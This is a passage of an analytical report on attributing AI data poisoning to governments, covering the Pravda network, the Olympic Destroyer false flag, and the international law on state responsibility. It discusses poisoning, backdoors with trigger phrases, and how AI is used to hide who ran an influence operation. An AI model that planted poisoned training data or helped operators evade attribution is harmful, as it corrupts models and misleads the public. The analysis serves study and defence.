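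The passage doesn't name an incident, a victim, a contractor or a government. Its footnote lists six works: a technical paper on attacks against database middleware, another on an early type of backdoor, two surveys of attacks, the NIST taxonomy, and a law article about big data and national security. Judging by their titles, none of them investigates who carried out a particular attack.

Until somebody names the incidents, an accuser who cites this sentence as proof that states poison models through contractors is relying on very little evidence. The incidents may still be real, and Hershkovitz may have had other reasons for the statement.

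### The case for deniable poisoning

Major Aaron Conti, a US Army lawyer, argues in *Data Poisoning as a Covert Weapon* (2025) that the United States should carry out data poisoning itself. The Lieber Institute at the West Point military academy published the piece, which gives Conti's personal view and not the army's.

The argument for poisoning is that China and Russia increasingly use AI for reconnaissance and targeting, so corrupting what those systems learn would weaken their forces before any fighting started. For example, an enemy drone might fail to recognise American vehicles. Poisoning data also costs less than finding and removing the poisoned data. Even the suspicion of poisoning is useful, because commanders who distrust their targeting software may go back to slower human methods.

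Conti's legal basis is Title 50 of the US Code, which covers war and national defence. It defines covert action as activity meant to influence conditions abroad without openly acknowledging the American role. The president must approve each operation in a written "finding", and the government must notify Congress. Conti thinks poisoning fits this definition and could begin in peacetime. The law of armed conflict would not be binding then, but Conti would still borrow its principles by choosing military systems, avoiding excessive harm to civilians, and acting only for a concrete military advantage.

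On this view, the best way to poison data is through an agent inside a foreign laboratory, contractor or data repository, who could do it in a way that is "difficult to detect and nearly impossible to attribute".

That last claim is doubtful. Conti also describes a compromised engineer as the most difficult and highest-risk option. A recruited insider may leave the usual traces of espionage, and may also confess and name a handler. Under American procedure, there would also be a signed document and several members of Congress who know about the operation. An insider's work may well stay unattributed while nobody notices it, but once there is a suspect, it could be one of the easier kinds of poisoning to attribute to a state.

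Conti concedes a good deal:

- Adversaries are vetting their data suppliers and monitoring their models, which makes lasting poisoning harder.
- They are also developing attacks of their own, and the United States is particularly exposed because it relies on open-source, commercial and foreign data.
- Poisoning only makes mistakes statistically more likely, and an adversary may keep using the damaged system anyway.
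- If that system then harms civilians, its owner may blame the United States.
- The practice could erode trust in AI around the world.

Conti nevertheless thinks that protecting American troops justifies poisoning, given legal oversight and careful targeting.

The essay gives investigators a reason to keep Western governments on the list of suspects, but it is not evidence that the United States has poisoned anything. Anyone who wants to frame the United States could also use the essay, because it provides a published motive and a description of what the operation ought to look like.

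### A forged fingerprint at the Olympics

The clearest example of such framing comes from ordinary hacking. On 9 February 2018, shortly before the opening ceremony of the Winter Olympics in Pyeongchang, South Korea, malware that researchers named Olympic Destroyer shut down display screens and Wi-Fi and took the Games' website offline, so visitors couldn't print their tickets. It also disabled the ski lifts at a nearby resort hotel.

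Within weeks, experts had suggested links to three countries. Kaspersky's *OlympicDestroyer is here to trick the industry* recounts that the Israeli firm Intezer saw links to Chinese groups, while another firm, Recorded Future, saw similarities to Lazarus, which is widely believed to be North Korean. The Washington Post quoted anonymous American officials who blamed Russian military spies. Microsoft said it had found a particular hacking tool in the malware, then withdrew the claim a couple of days later.

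Kaspersky's own best clue pointed to Lazarus. Many Windows programs contain a Rich header, a hidden list of the tools used to build them. The one in Olympic Destroyer's file-wiping component exactly matched a header from earlier Lazarus malware, and matched no other file in Kaspersky's collection. Few people knew that investigators used Rich headers in this way, so the header looked like a clue the attackers had left by mistake.

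Other evidence did not fit Lazarus. The group had protected its programs with passwords of 30 or more characters, but this program's password was "123". North Korea also had no obvious reason to wreck a ceremony that Kim Jong-un's sister was attending. The researchers therefore compared the header with the program it was supposed to describe. The header listed a version of Microsoft's programming tools from the 1990s, but the program referred to a Windows file that did not exist when those tools came out, and it started up with code that only the 2010 version produces. Kaspersky concluded that someone had deliberately copied the header from a Lazarus file.

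The attackers apparently forgot to fake the Rich header in a second version of the wiper, so that header was genuine. If its timestamp is right, they built this version at 10:42, after the attack on the hotels had begun at around 9:00 GMT. It no longer waited an hour before shutting computers down, so they were probably in a hurry.

Proof that the evidence was forged did not show who had forged it. Kaspersky traced one of the attackers' servers from Argentina to a reseller in Bulgaria and then to a customer who used a commercial privacy service in Norway to hide their identity. A related web domain led to a contact address on a network in Kazakhstan, but Kaspersky could trace it no further. Several of the attackers' habits resembled those of Sofacy, a Russian-language group, but Kaspersky, a Russian company, wondered whether somebody was trying to frame Sofacy as well. Britain publicly blamed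 Russia in October 2020, two years and eight months after the attack, in a statement cited in CCDCOE's *Olympic Destroyer (2018)*, a case summary from a NATO-accredited research centre.

The forgery failed because the header had to match the rest of a complicated program. A page of prose has far fewer details that could be inconsistent, so investigators who suspect a false flag in poisoned text have to look for contradictions outside the text, for instance between the language of a page and the payment records of the site that carried it.

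### What AI takes away, and what it adds

Language was never strong evidence, and AI has made it weaker. Lohn points out that if Russian and Chinese operators have the same AI write an attack script, the script does little to tell them apart. They can also have the AI imitate somebody else. AI can obscure who wrote the text on a web page in the same ways.

Operators already use AI to disguise their origins. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes people who used ChatGPT to promote the International Burke Institute, a supposed community of experts based in Israel. They told it to remove any linguistic sign that they were Russian. But an article on the institute's website, which they had not written with ChatGPT, mentioned Germany's "Svetofor coalition". Germans called that government the traffic-light coalition, after its parties' colors, and "svetofor"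 means "traffic light" in Russian and several other Slavic languages. A translation program had probably left the word untranslated.

AI agents may also hide their operators' working hours, because they can work overnight and without breaks. Lunch breaks helped identify the Chinese officers whom the United States indicted in 2014. Lee describes an attack on Taiwan in July 2026 in which up to eight AI agents worked over four days, mapped 21 government systems, broke into at least 85 accounts and copied more than 2,500 personnel records. The Israeli firm that analysed the attack could not determine which AI model the agents had used.

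Several clues remain even if an AI carries out the whole operation. Lohn lists motive, the location and ownership of the servers, and the communications of leaders and commanders. Most of these clues concern the sponsor more than the operator, so secret intelligence becomes more important. AI may also help investigators by searching more data than human analysts could.

Commercial AI services also create a kind of evidence that did not exist a few years ago. The Burke Institute's promoters revealed to OpenAI that they were Russian when they asked ChatGPT to hide it. OpenAI's *Operation “VAGue Focus”* (2025) describes accounts that translated messages from Chinese into English. The recipients saw only the English, but OpenAI could see that the operators wrote in Chinese and mostly worked mainland Chinese business hours. An investigator with 240 suspicious pages should therefore ask the large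 AI companies whether any of their models generated them.

Tracing an operator through company records works only if the operator uses a company that checks its records and publishes what it finds. Lee argues that operations using Chinese models are harder to trace because the companies behind those models do not report criminal use. An operator that runs a downloaded model on its own computers leaves no company records. OpenAI's reports therefore describe operators that were willing to use an American service, and these may be less careful than the others.

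### Putting numbers on the case

Doubts about the four findings compound, but they are rarely equal. Suppose the investigators in the marketing-firm case are 90% sure that somebody corrupted the model on purpose, 80% sure that these pages caused the misbehaviour, 70% sure that the firm placed them, and 60% sure that the firm was acting for its government.

| Claim | Calculation | Probability |
|---|---|---|
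| Somebody corrupted the model on purpose | 0.9 | 90% |
| ... using these pages | 0.9 × 0.8 | 72% |
| ... which this firm placed | 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 | 50% |
| ... on behalf of this government | 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.6 | 30% |

If this whole account has a 30% chance of being right, the chance that the government was responsible is higher than 30%, because it might have used a different firm or different pages.

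Better evidence helps most where the case is weakest. Complete certainty that the poisoning was deliberate would raise the total only to 34%, while raising the final 60% to 90%, perhaps with a leaked contract, would bring it to 45%. The investigators could also claim less, saying with 72% confidence that somebody deliberately poisoned the model with these pages, without naming the firm or the government.

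Odds make it easiest to work out the value of a single clue. Suppose that, before seeing the clue, the investigators put the chance that the government was behind the pages at 20%, or odds of 1 to 4. They notice that the pages repeat unusual phrases that the government's news agency often uses. They estimate an 80% chance of seeing those phrases if the government did it and a 10% chance if somebody else did. The clue is eight times as likely if the government did it, so the odds become 8 to 4, and the probability rises to 67%.

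Anyone can copy a phrase, though. Suppose that one in nine of the other possible culprits would plant those phrases in order to frame the government. The chance of seeing them if somebody else did it is then

(8/9 × 10%) + (1/9 × 100%) = 20%

The clue is now only four times as likely if the government did it as if someone else did, so the odds become 4 to 4, or a probability of 50%. Eight out of nine of the other suspects are not forging anything, but the possibility that one would has halved the clue's weight.

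More clues of the same kind help less than one might expect, because somebody who plants one will probably plant the others as well. Without forgers, two independent clues of this strength would multiply the odds by 64 and bring the probability to 94%. If the one in nine who plants clues always plants both, the chance of seeing both is 64% if the government did it and 12% if somebody else did, which brings the probability to only 57%. A clue that is hard to plant, such as a third country's bank records, would be much stronger evidence than another suspicious phrase.

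All these inputs are guesses. The calculation is still useful, because investigators who disagree about the answer can find out which guess they disagree about.

### What "high confidence" means

Governments seldom express how sure they are as a percentage. Instead, they say they have "high confidence" in a judgement. Intelligence agencies use the phrase to describe how good the evidence is, though many readers take it to mean that the judgement is very probably true.

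American agencies have a separate vocabulary for probability. Intelligence Community Directive 203, which sets the standards for their analysts, defines "likely" as 55% to 80%, "very likely" as 80% to 95%, and "almost certain" as 95% to 99%. To avoid confusion, it bars analysts from putting a confidence level and a probability in the same sentence. The confidence levels have looser meanings, and the last column of the table gives an invented example of each for a poisoning case.

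| Confidence | Usual meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| High | Good information from several sources | An intercepted order, bank records and the developer's logs all agree |
| Moderate | Credible and plausible, but not good enough or not well enough corroborated | One reliable informant names the ministry, and the server records fit |
| Low | Scanty, fragmentary or doubtful | The wording of the pages and an obvious beneficiary |

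A judgement made with high confidence can still be wrong, and agencies can disagree about how much confidence a judgement deserves. In January 2017 American intelligence agencies jointly assessed that Vladimir Putin had tried to help Donald Trump win the 2016 election. The CIA and the FBI had high confidence in that judgement, and the NSA had moderate confidence.

In the example of the copied phrases, the investigators' estimate ranges from 50% to 67% depending on how many forgers they assume, which they have no good way to count. They might reasonably call the government's involvement "likely", but they should have low confidence in that judgement. An ambiguous intercepted order might leave the probability at about 67% but give them better grounds for it.

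A confidence level also applies only to the judgement it accompanies. In the Burke Institute case, OpenAI found that the accounts "very likely originated in Russia". It could not determine how the operators were connected to a few people in Israel who seemed to represent the institute, and it did not name anyone who ordered the campaign. A newspaper could shorten this to "Russia very likely behind fake institute", and most readers would take "Russia" to mean the Russian government.

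## A worked case: the Pravda network

The best-documented candidate for data poisoning by a state is the Pravda network, a large set of websites that republish pro-Kremlin news in dozens of languages. When each of the four findings is judged on its own evidence, only the one about the operator is firmly established. Nobody has yet shown that the network changed what any model learned in training. Many people still treat the case as settled. Hershkovitz, for example, lists it under "State-Level AI and Wikipedia Poisoning".

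### What the sites publish

The sites carry only copied material. Software takes articles from Russian news outlets and posts from the messaging app Telegram, translates them, and republishes them on sites for particular countries, languages or subjects, such as NATO or Donald Trump. DFRLab, a research group at the American think tank Atlantic Council, counts more than 150 sites and 80 languages in *Sanctioned Kremlin-affiliated content persists via Pravda Network* (2026). In March 2026 the sites copied most from TASS, RIA Novosti, Lenta, Komsomolskaya Pravda and RT, all of which DFRLab describes as state-sponsored.

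On 3 February 2026, for example, twenty of the sites reported that Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, had told Belgium's prime minister in a call that the situation at the front was "catastrophic". The story came from the website of a local Belgian radio station that normally covers entertainment. No other Belgian or Ukrainian outlet reported the call, and DFRLab thinks it probably never happened.

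The usual figure for the network's output is 3.6 million articles a year, from the American Sunlight Project's *A Pro-Russia Content Network Foreshadows the Automated Future of Info Ops* (2025). The project, a non-profit that studies disinformation, counted the articles on ten randomly chosen sites over 48 hours and scaled the average up to all 97 sites it knew of. More than half of the articles in the sample came from the Serbian site, and without it the same method gives about two million a year. But the sample also missed some of the busiest sites, including the American one, which published 3,474 articles in 48 hours. The network clearly publishes millions of articles a year, but the exact figure is unreliable.

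### Who runs them

VIGINUM, the French government agency that watches for foreign interference online, exposed the network in February 2024. At the time it knew of 193 sites. Some were aimed at towns in Russia and Ukraine, and a newer group was aimed at Western countries.

VIGINUM (2024) first showed that the sites belonged to one network. The Western-facing sites shared an IP address on a server in Russia and had the same page code, design and external links. VIGINUM also had high confidence that these sites shared infrastructure with a group of sites about Ukraine whose domain names end in "-news.ru".

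The second part of VIGINUM's report *Portal Kombat* (2024) identifies the company behind the network's sites as TigerWeb, a web-development firm in Simferopol, in Russian-occupied Crimea. Archived copies of the oldest sites credit TigerWeb with "development and technical support" at the foot of the page. Even older copies, from 2014, show an email address belonging to the firm's head, Yevgeny Shevchenko. TigerWeb's website also had a page whose URL contained the name of one of the "-news.ru" sites.

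These clues are convincing mainly because they are old. To frame TigerWeb, somebody would have needed to put its name on obscure local news sites years before the Western-facing sites existed, then wait for a web archive to save the pages. The firm also seems to have become reluctant to be linked to this work. It puts its logo on the sites it builds for ordinary businesses, but it removed the logo from the news sites and left them out of its list of projects.

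Domain registrations suggest a single operator too, since 30 of the sites were registered within a few minutes on 29 November 2018. A later investigation, DFRLab's *Russia’s so-called “Pravda” network expands worldwide* (2025), also uses forensic analysis of the websites to link the network to TigerWeb and its owner. This is about as strong as evidence of the operator gets for an operation that works entirely in public.

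### What ties the firm to the Russian government

VIGINUM did not conclude that the Russian government ran the network. It suggested that TigerWeb might be providing a service for a client VIGINUM could not identify. That would make TigerWeb a proxy, but the client could be a ministry, an intelligence service or a wealthy patriot.

The evidence about the client is thin. In 2015 and 2016 Shevchenko was a project manager at Krymtechnologii, a firm under Crimea's information ministry that builds websites for the regional government. VIGINUM considers this a key fact, but he left almost seven years before the first sites aimed at Western audiences appeared. The network also resembles Inforos, a group of websites that the United States attributes to Russian military intelligence, the GRU. The two share technical features, and both created few new sites between the end of 2013 and late 2018. VIGINUM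 could not confirm a direct link, and the similarities might only mean that one developer copied another. From October 2023, 304 automated accounts belonging to Doppelgänger, another Russian influence campaign, shared six links to Pravda articles. Somebody in that campaign evidently found the articles useful, but sharing them didn't require any connection to the network.

The European Union went further in July 2025, when it froze any assets that TigerWeb and Shevchenko hold there. The Council of the European Union's *Council Decision (CFSP) 2025/1443* (2025) describes both as helping to carry out policies attributable to the Russian government. Neither entry mentions an order, contract, payment or official. By contrast, the entry for Aleksey Shavrov, a GRU officer on the same list, says that he told an associate which messages to spread and paid for the published articles. The Council may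 be withholding similar evidence about TigerWeb, but it has not claimed to have any.

The Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation (EU) 2024/2642* (2024), which sets the criteria for these sanctions, does not require such evidence. A company qualifies if it supports, benefits from or facilitates Russian government policies that threaten the EU's stability, for example by spreading manipulated information. A company can do that without any contact with Russian officials. The sanctions are therefore an official statement that TigerWeb serves Russian policy, but not public proof that the Russian state directs or pays it.

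The network's funding is another hint of state involvement. Sites with almost no readers can't earn much from advertising, so whoever pays for them presumably has another reason. But automated copying is cheap, and Shevchenko could be running the sites out of conviction.

### Is it aimed at AI?

The idea that the network targets AI models comes from the American Sunlight Project, which coined the term "LLM grooming" for planting material in the hope that large language models (LLMs) will absorb and repeat it. The project inferred this purpose mostly from how badly the sites serve people. The sites have no search function, the scrolling often fails, and photographs overlap the text. The Chinese version of one article calls the BRICS group of countries "BRIKS", a spelling carried over from Russian. In December 2024, the American site had 955 visits, which lasted 29 seconds on average. Half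 of the network's 67 Telegram channels had eight subscribers or fewer.

The project argues that Russian propagandists are willing to spend money to attract human readers when they want them, and points to RT's well-designed websites. If the Pravda sites publish so much without trying to attract readers, their intended audience is probably software. The argument is reasonable, but "software" includes search engines, and several other motives fit at least some of the facts.

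| Possible motive | What fits | What doesn't fit |
|---|---|---|
| Influencing AI models | Huge volume, few readers, pages that crawlers can easily collect | The operator was mass-producing news sites long before chatbots |
| Getting round EU bans on Russian media | The sites copy banned outlets and reach EU countries | Few readers; there are also sites about Mali and North Korea |
| Ranking highly in search results | The sites use search-engine optimisation, a TigerWeb speciality | It has brought them very little traffic |
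| Making a story seem widely reported | One story appears on many sites at once | Few people visit even one of them |
| Impressing a paymaster | Millions of articles look good in a progress report | Nobody has identified a paymaster |

The motives can also overlap, as the American Sunlight Project acknowledges for the ones it considers. Its argument from timing is weaker. It notes that the network began in February 2023, three months after the release of ChatGPT. But Shevchenko was already registering automated news sites in 2013, including 25 on one day in December, and the newer sites look like an expansion of the same business into more languages.

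Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, raise another difficulty. Someone trying to mislead chatbots would do best to concentrate on obscure subjects, where false pages have little competition, but the Pravda sites copy everything, including news that Western media cover thoroughly. They also note that Kremlin campaigns often exaggerate their influence to justify their budgets, which would make the paymaster theory more plausible.

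The closest thing to a statement of intent comes from John Mark Dougan, an American fugitive who makes propaganda in Moscow. In January 2025 he told a conference of Russian officials that by spreading Russian narratives "we can actually change worldwide AI". The Pravda sites republish some of Dougan's fabrications, but there is no public evidence that he runs them or speaks for those who do. His speech shows that Russian officials had heard of the idea by the time the network was nearly two years old.

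Claims about the network's purpose have become more confident over time, with little new evidence. In February 2025 the American Sunlight Project wrote that it "may have been custom-built" to flood language models. In early March the company NewsGuard said it had "confirmed" this aim, but it had tested only chatbots' answers, which can't show why someone built the network. By April 2026 DFRLab was writing "almost certainly", which in American intelligence reports means a probability of at least 95%. As new evidence, DFRLab noted that the main English-language site gives crawlers a list of its pages, but ordinary websites also publish such lists to help search engines.

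### What chatbots look up

Whatever its purpose, the network could affect a chatbot through retrieval or training. The two best-known studies tested chatbots that search the web, so they mostly concern retrieval.

NewsGuard's *A well-funded Moscow-based global ‘news’ network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (2025) reports a test of ten leading chatbots on 15 false claims that the network had spread. NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sites, put each claim to each chatbot as a neutral question, as a question that assumed the claim was true, and as a request from someone who wanted to produce misinformation. Of the 450 answers, 33.6% repeated the false claim, 48.2% debunked it and 18.2% did neither.

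One of the questions was why Zelensky had banned Truth Social, Donald Trump's social network. He hadn't, and the app had never been available in Ukraine, but six of the ten chatbots accepted the false premise and gave reasons for the ban. Another question concerned a staged video of Ukrainian soldiers burning an effigy of Trump. One chatbot cited a Pravda article dated 20 February 2025, only weeks before NewsGuard published its results. A model could hardly have learned from the article in training that quickly, so the chatbot must have looked it up.

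The headline figure of a third calls for caution. Only 56 answers linked to a Pravda article, and some of those debunked the claim. At least 95 of the 151 false answers therefore had no visible connection with the network, although two of the chatbots never cite sources. A third of the prompts were deliberate attempts to obtain misinformation, and NewsGuard doesn't give separate results for them. NewsGuard also had a commercial interest, because at the same time it launched a service to protect AI companies from foreign influence operations.

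The report also claims that 3.6 million articles from 2024 "are now incorporated in the outputs" of Western AI systems. That number is the American Sunlight Project's estimate of how much the network publishes, based on a sample from early 2025. NewsGuard found chatbots citing 92 articles.

Alyukov and colleagues, at British and Swiss universities, ran their own test in April 2025 and published it in a Harvard journal. They asked four chatbots 13 yes-or-no questions, using four separate sessions of each chatbot in Manchester and four in Bern.

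| | NewsGuard | Alyukov and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbots | 10 | 4 |
| Questions | 15 false claims, each put in three ways | 13, including 5 from NewsGuard |
| Answers | 450 | 416 |
| Answers that repeated a false claim | 33.6% | 5% |
| Answers that linked to a Pravda site | 12% | 8% |

The studies disagree much more about how often chatbots repeat false claims than about how often they cite Pravda. The leading and malicious prompts probably explain much of the difference. Alyukov and colleagues also criticize NewsGuard for not publishing its full list of prompts, so nobody can check them.

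The detailed results make Pravda look even less important. Google's Gemini gave 14 of the 21 false answers but never linked to a Pravda site. Microsoft's Copilot gave 28 of the 34 answers with Pravda links. Only four answers used a Pravda link to support a false claim. Most of the others warned that the claim was unverified or came from a known disinformation source, though about a third treated Pravda as one side of "conflicting reports".

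All 34 links to Pravda appeared in answers to questions about obscure claims, such as whether the Pentagon supervises 13 biological weapons laboratories in Armenia. None appeared in answers to the three questions about well-known claims, such as whether NATO forces are fighting in Ukraine. Alyukov and colleagues conclude that the cause is "data voids", subjects with so little reliable coverage that a search returns unreliable sources instead.

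This is a good explanation of why a chatbot retrieves a bad page, but the article's subtitle goes further and attributes the references to "information gaps, not manipulation". They could easily reflect both. Planted text would work best where coverage is thin, so finding Pravda there does not show that nobody planted it. The researchers accept that they can't rule out a campaign aimed at such gaps, and they call their study preliminary. Three of the four chatbots nearly always gave the same answer when asked again, so the 416 answers to 13 questions contain much less information than 416 independent answers would.

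Neither study could show that a chatbot would have answered correctly without Pravda. NewsGuard points out that blocking the sites wouldn't solve the problem, since chatbots could find the same falsehoods in the Russian outlets that Pravda copies. Removing the Pravda pages from the search results and asking the question again would settle this. Investigators can run a similar test on a database of documents, but only the companies that operate the chatbots and search engines can run this one.

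### What models may have learned

Evidence about training is harder to get because the big AI companies keep their training data secret. DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline*, from April 2026, therefore starts with Common Crawl, a public archive that collects roughly two billion web pages a month and supplies many developers with text. By November 2025 the archive held about 40,000 pages from the English-language Pravda site, up from 37 a year earlier.

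DFRLab concludes from this and other tests that training data "has already been compromised". But a page in the archive may not be used for training, because developers filter the pages and delete duplicates, and Pravda's articles are copies. If a developer deletes a Pravda page and keeps the RT original, the model still learns the Russian version of events, but Pravda has contributed nothing.

DFRLab also cites the 250-document experiment. Those documents all taught the model one crude behaviour, while the 40,000 Pravda pages, though far more numerous, cover every subject in the Russian news.

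To test whether a model had learned from such material, DFRLab gave Llama 3.1 405B Base the opening sentence of an article and checked whether it continued with the rest. Llama 3.1 405B Base is a large open model from Meta that has not been further trained to act as a chatbot.

| Material | In Common Crawl | Did Llama recite it? |
|---|---|---|
| RT article on American "biolabs" in Ukraine, January 2023 | At least 17 copies in 2023 | Yes, almost word for word |
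| Doppelgänger's site, Reliable Russian News | Nearly 10,000 pages in 2023 | No |
| Pravda, in English | 37 pages by November 2024, about 40,000 a year later | Not testable |

The test couldn't assess Pravda because Llama's knowledge ends in December 2023, before the network published most of its articles. Newer models might have learned from them, but companies rarely release models this large in their raw form. Chatbots such as ChatGPT are less suitable because their later training hides what the raw model would have written.

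Llama's ability to recite the RT article is good evidence that it was trained on that text, but DFRLab did not test whether the article changed its answers about biolabs. The failure with Doppelgänger does not prove that Llama wasn't trained on that site, since models mostly memorise text that appears many times in their training data. The comparison does show that 10,000 pages in the archive may leave no trace that an outsider can find.

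### The Chinese sites that crawlers could not read

The same audit covers Glassbridge, a network of Chinese public-relations firms that distribute Chinese state media under other names. Google identified it in 2024. Common Crawl has archived many of its websites, but the copies that DFRLab checked contained no articles. The sites use JavaScript to load their text in the reader's browser, and Common Crawl's software doesn't run JavaScript. Llama therefore couldn't reproduce any articles from those copies.

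Some Glassbridge sites also carry press releases as ordinary text, and these did get through. Llama reproduced almost exactly a 2023 release from CGTN, a Chinese state broadcaster, advertising a documentary on the Iraq War. But PR Newswire, a commercial service that sends announcements to many websites, also distributed the release, so Llama may have learned it elsewhere.

Glassbridge shows the risk of inferring purpose from results. A web design choice that probably had nothing to do with AI determined whether its articles could enter a training corpus at all. Pravda's pages are easy for crawlers to read, which may also be accidental.

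### How the four findings stand

| Finding | Verdict on the public evidence |
|---|---|
| TigerWeb operates the sites | Established |
| It acts for the Russian state | It clearly serves Russian policy; nobody has published proof of orders or funding |
| The purpose was to corrupt AI | Plausible, along with several other motives |
| The pages changed what AI systems say | Through retrieval: established for some answers, mostly on obscure subjects, though the overall effect is disputed. Through training: not shown |

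On current evidence, a government could justifiably say that a Crimean company under EU sanctions runs a propaganda network and that some chatbots have repeated falsehoods from its pages, but not that Russia has poisoned Western AI models.

Investigators also had unusual advantages. TigerWeb ran hundreds of similar sites for a decade, signed the early ones, and left them online. Someone planting a backdoor might need only a few hundred documents, with no common design and no history of earlier work, and would have good reason to avoid any links between them. That operator would be much harder to find, but the purpose might be easier to prove, because a meaningless trigger phrase has no use except to control a model, while a propaganda article can always be explained as propaganda.

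## What international law requires before a state is held responsible

A state is responsible for an act only if the act is legally attributable to it and breaks a rule that binds it. Even if a leaked contract shows that the marketing firm behind the 240 false pages was working for a ministry, the government may not have broken international law. Whether data poisoning breaks a rule is often the harder question, because no treaty mentions it and governments disagree about how the general rules apply.

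### Whose act it is

In 2001 the International Law Commission, a United Nations body of legal experts, completed a set of articles on state responsibility. They are not a treaty, but courts and governments largely accept them as customary law, which binds states without one. Four of them cover most of the operators an investigator is likely to find:

- Article 4 makes a state responsible for its own organs, such as ministries, armies and town councils.
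- Article 5 adds outside bodies that the state's law empowers to exercise governmental authority, such as a security firm that guards prisoners.
- Article 8 covers private people and groups who act on the state's instructions or under its direction or control.
- Article 11 covers conduct that a state later acknowledges and adopts as its own.

If an army unit plants false pages about a border village, Article 4 makes this the state's act, whatever the rank of the officer who approved it. The state remains responsible even if the unit exceeded its orders, as long as its members were acting in their official capacity. A soldier who poisons a dataset at home for a private client is not acting in that capacity. Like the army, provincial governments are state organs. If a Chinese provincial government ordered the pages from a Chinese company, the order would legally be China's act, whatever the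 official's motive.

A private data vendor that sells to a ministry is harder to classify. Selling data is not a governmental power, so Article 5 is unlikely to apply, and the accuser has to rely on Article 8 and prove that the state instructed, directed or controlled the poisoning itself. If the ministry ordered articles about tourism and the vendor added false reports on its own initiative, the poisoning is probably not the state's act. A state that gives private people lawful instructions is generally not responsible if they carry them out unlawfully. Proof that the state owns the vendor would not be enough either.

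If volunteers flooded the web with false pages and a minister called them patriots on television, that praise alone would not make the state responsible under Article 11. The best-known case of a state becoming responsible for private actions by adopting them is the seizure of the American embassy in Tehran in 1979. The militants who stormed it were not acting for the state, although Iran was at fault for failing to protect the building. Ayatollah Khomeini then announced that the occupation would continue, to put pressure on the United States, and other Iranian authorities went along with this. The International Court of Justice held that the occupation was an act of the Iranian state from then on. A state would be in a similar position if its minister took over the volunteers' websites and kept the false pages online.

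### How much control is enough

In the 1980s the United States financed and supplied the contras, rebels who were fighting Nicaragua's government. The International Court of Justice ruled in 1986 that the United States was responsible for the support it gave, but not for the contras' own abuses. General control over a force that depended heavily on American help was not enough, and Nicaragua would have had to prove that the United States had "effective control" of the operations in which the abuses took place.

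The court applied the same test to the massacre at Srebrenica in July 1995, when Bosnian Serb forces killed more than 7,000 Bosnian Muslim men. The International Court of Justice's summary of its judgment, *Application of the Convention on the Prevention and Punishment of the Crime* (2007), describes how Serbia gave those forces considerable military and financial support and paid some of their officers' salaries. The court still found that Serbia had neither ordered nor controlled the massacre. It also found that the killers were not so completely dependent on Serbia that they were in effect its organs.

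In the case of Duško Tadić in 1999, the war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia used a looser test, "overall control", which requires a state to help plan and supervise a group's operations as well as pay and equip it. But the judges were deciding whether a war was international, not whether a state was responsible, and they limited the test to organised armed groups. The majority of the International Court of Justice kept to effective control in the Srebrenica judgment (2007). The court's vice-president, Awn Al-Khasawneh, dissented, preferring overall control for cases in which a state and a group share the aim of committing international crimes.

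The choice of test could decide the vendor's case, assuming that overall control can apply to a company at all.

| What the investigator can prove | Instructions or effective control | Overall control |
|---|---|---|
| The ministry supplies 80% of the vendor's income | No | No |
| The ministry also helps to plan and supervise its work in general | Probably not | Yes |
| An official ordered pages to corrupt a particular model | Yes | Yes |

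The public evidence about TigerWeb, the firm behind the Pravda network, doesn't meet even the standard in the first row. The European Union's sanctions on the firm did not depend on either test.

### Force and intervention

A state is not responsible for a lawful act, even if its head of government ordered it. Gary Corn and Eric Talbot Jensen, two American law professors, argue in Articles of War's *Lieber Studies Big Data Volume* that data poisoning could often be lawful. They ask whether the United States could lawfully corrupt the data that China uses to develop AI. China's research is not an armed attack, and in most cases it does not break the rule against intervention, so the poisoning would usually have to be lawful in itself rather than excused as self-defence or as a response to a wrongful act by China.

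The UN Charter forbids states from using force against each other, with exceptions for consent, self-defence and action that the Security Council authorises. Corn and Jensen think data poisoning is unlikely to amount to force. They note that no state has called Stuxnet a use of force, even though it broke machinery and many lawyers think it qualifies.

A state can also break international law without using force, by intervening in another state's affairs. Intervention is unlawful if it coerces the victim on a matter the victim is entitled to decide for itself, such as its political or economic system. Corn and Jensen argue that whether corrupting data is coercive depends on the result the attacker intends. If the United States meant to dictate China's actions or deprive it of some protected right, the operation might be unlawful. Its legality would also depend heavily on where the data came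 from and how far the AI system had developed. They do not recommend such an operation, but they conclude that a carefully designed one might break no rule, since no rule forbids sabotage as such.

This cautious argument seems sound as an account of the rules on force and intervention. In practice, it also favours the poisoner, because intention is one of the hardest things to prove in a poisoning case. On this view, an accuser has to prove both that somebody corrupted the model on purpose and what they hoped to achieve.

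The argument that data poisoning merely edits data is weakest when people could die. In *Cyber and International Law in the 21st Century*, Jeremy Wright (2018), then Britain's attorney general, said that if bombing an air traffic control tower and bringing down aircraft would be unlawful, a cyber operation with the same lethal effects is too. A state that poisons the model in another country's air-defence system, knowing that the system may then fire on airliners, would have trouble arguing that it had only edited some data.

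### Sovereignty

Many governments believe that a cyber operation can violate a state's sovereignty without being forcible or coercive, but they disagree about when it does. *The AI Sovereignty Paradox* (Kurosaki, 2026) groups these governments by their views, and the last column of the table applies each view to hacking into a developer's computers and planting bad data.

| View | Who holds it | Planting data by hacking |
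|---|---|---|
| Any unauthorised access violates sovereignty | France, the African Union, Austria | Unlawful at once |
| Only physical damage, loss of function or interference with government functions does | Japan and most Western states | Unlawful if the victim can show one of these |
| There is no separate rule on sovereignty | Britain | Unlawful only as intervention or force |
| Uncommitted | United States | Unlawful "in certain circumstances" |

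The *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, an influential study by legal experts, also takes the effects-based view in the second row. Kurosaki thinks this view suits poisoning badly. A backdoor does no physical damage, and although the model has arguably lost some function from the moment of poisoning, nobody can demonstrate this until it misbehaves, perhaps years later. Kurosaki believes the British approach offers even less protection, since secretly altering training data doesn't stop a government from choosing its own policies.

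Britain's position may be a little broader than that. In the UK Government's *International law in future frontiers*, a later attorney general argued that disruptive cyber operations can be coercive even if nobody can name a specific decision the victim was forced to take or prevented from taking. Poisoning a model that a tax office relies on might count as coercive.

Kurosaki sees customary law moving towards treating unauthorised access alone as a violation, which would protect developers from the moment of an intrusion. But much poisoning involves no intrusion. Buying expired domains, the cheap method that Kurosaki cites, does not involve accessing anyone else's computer, so a rule against unauthorised access would not cover it.

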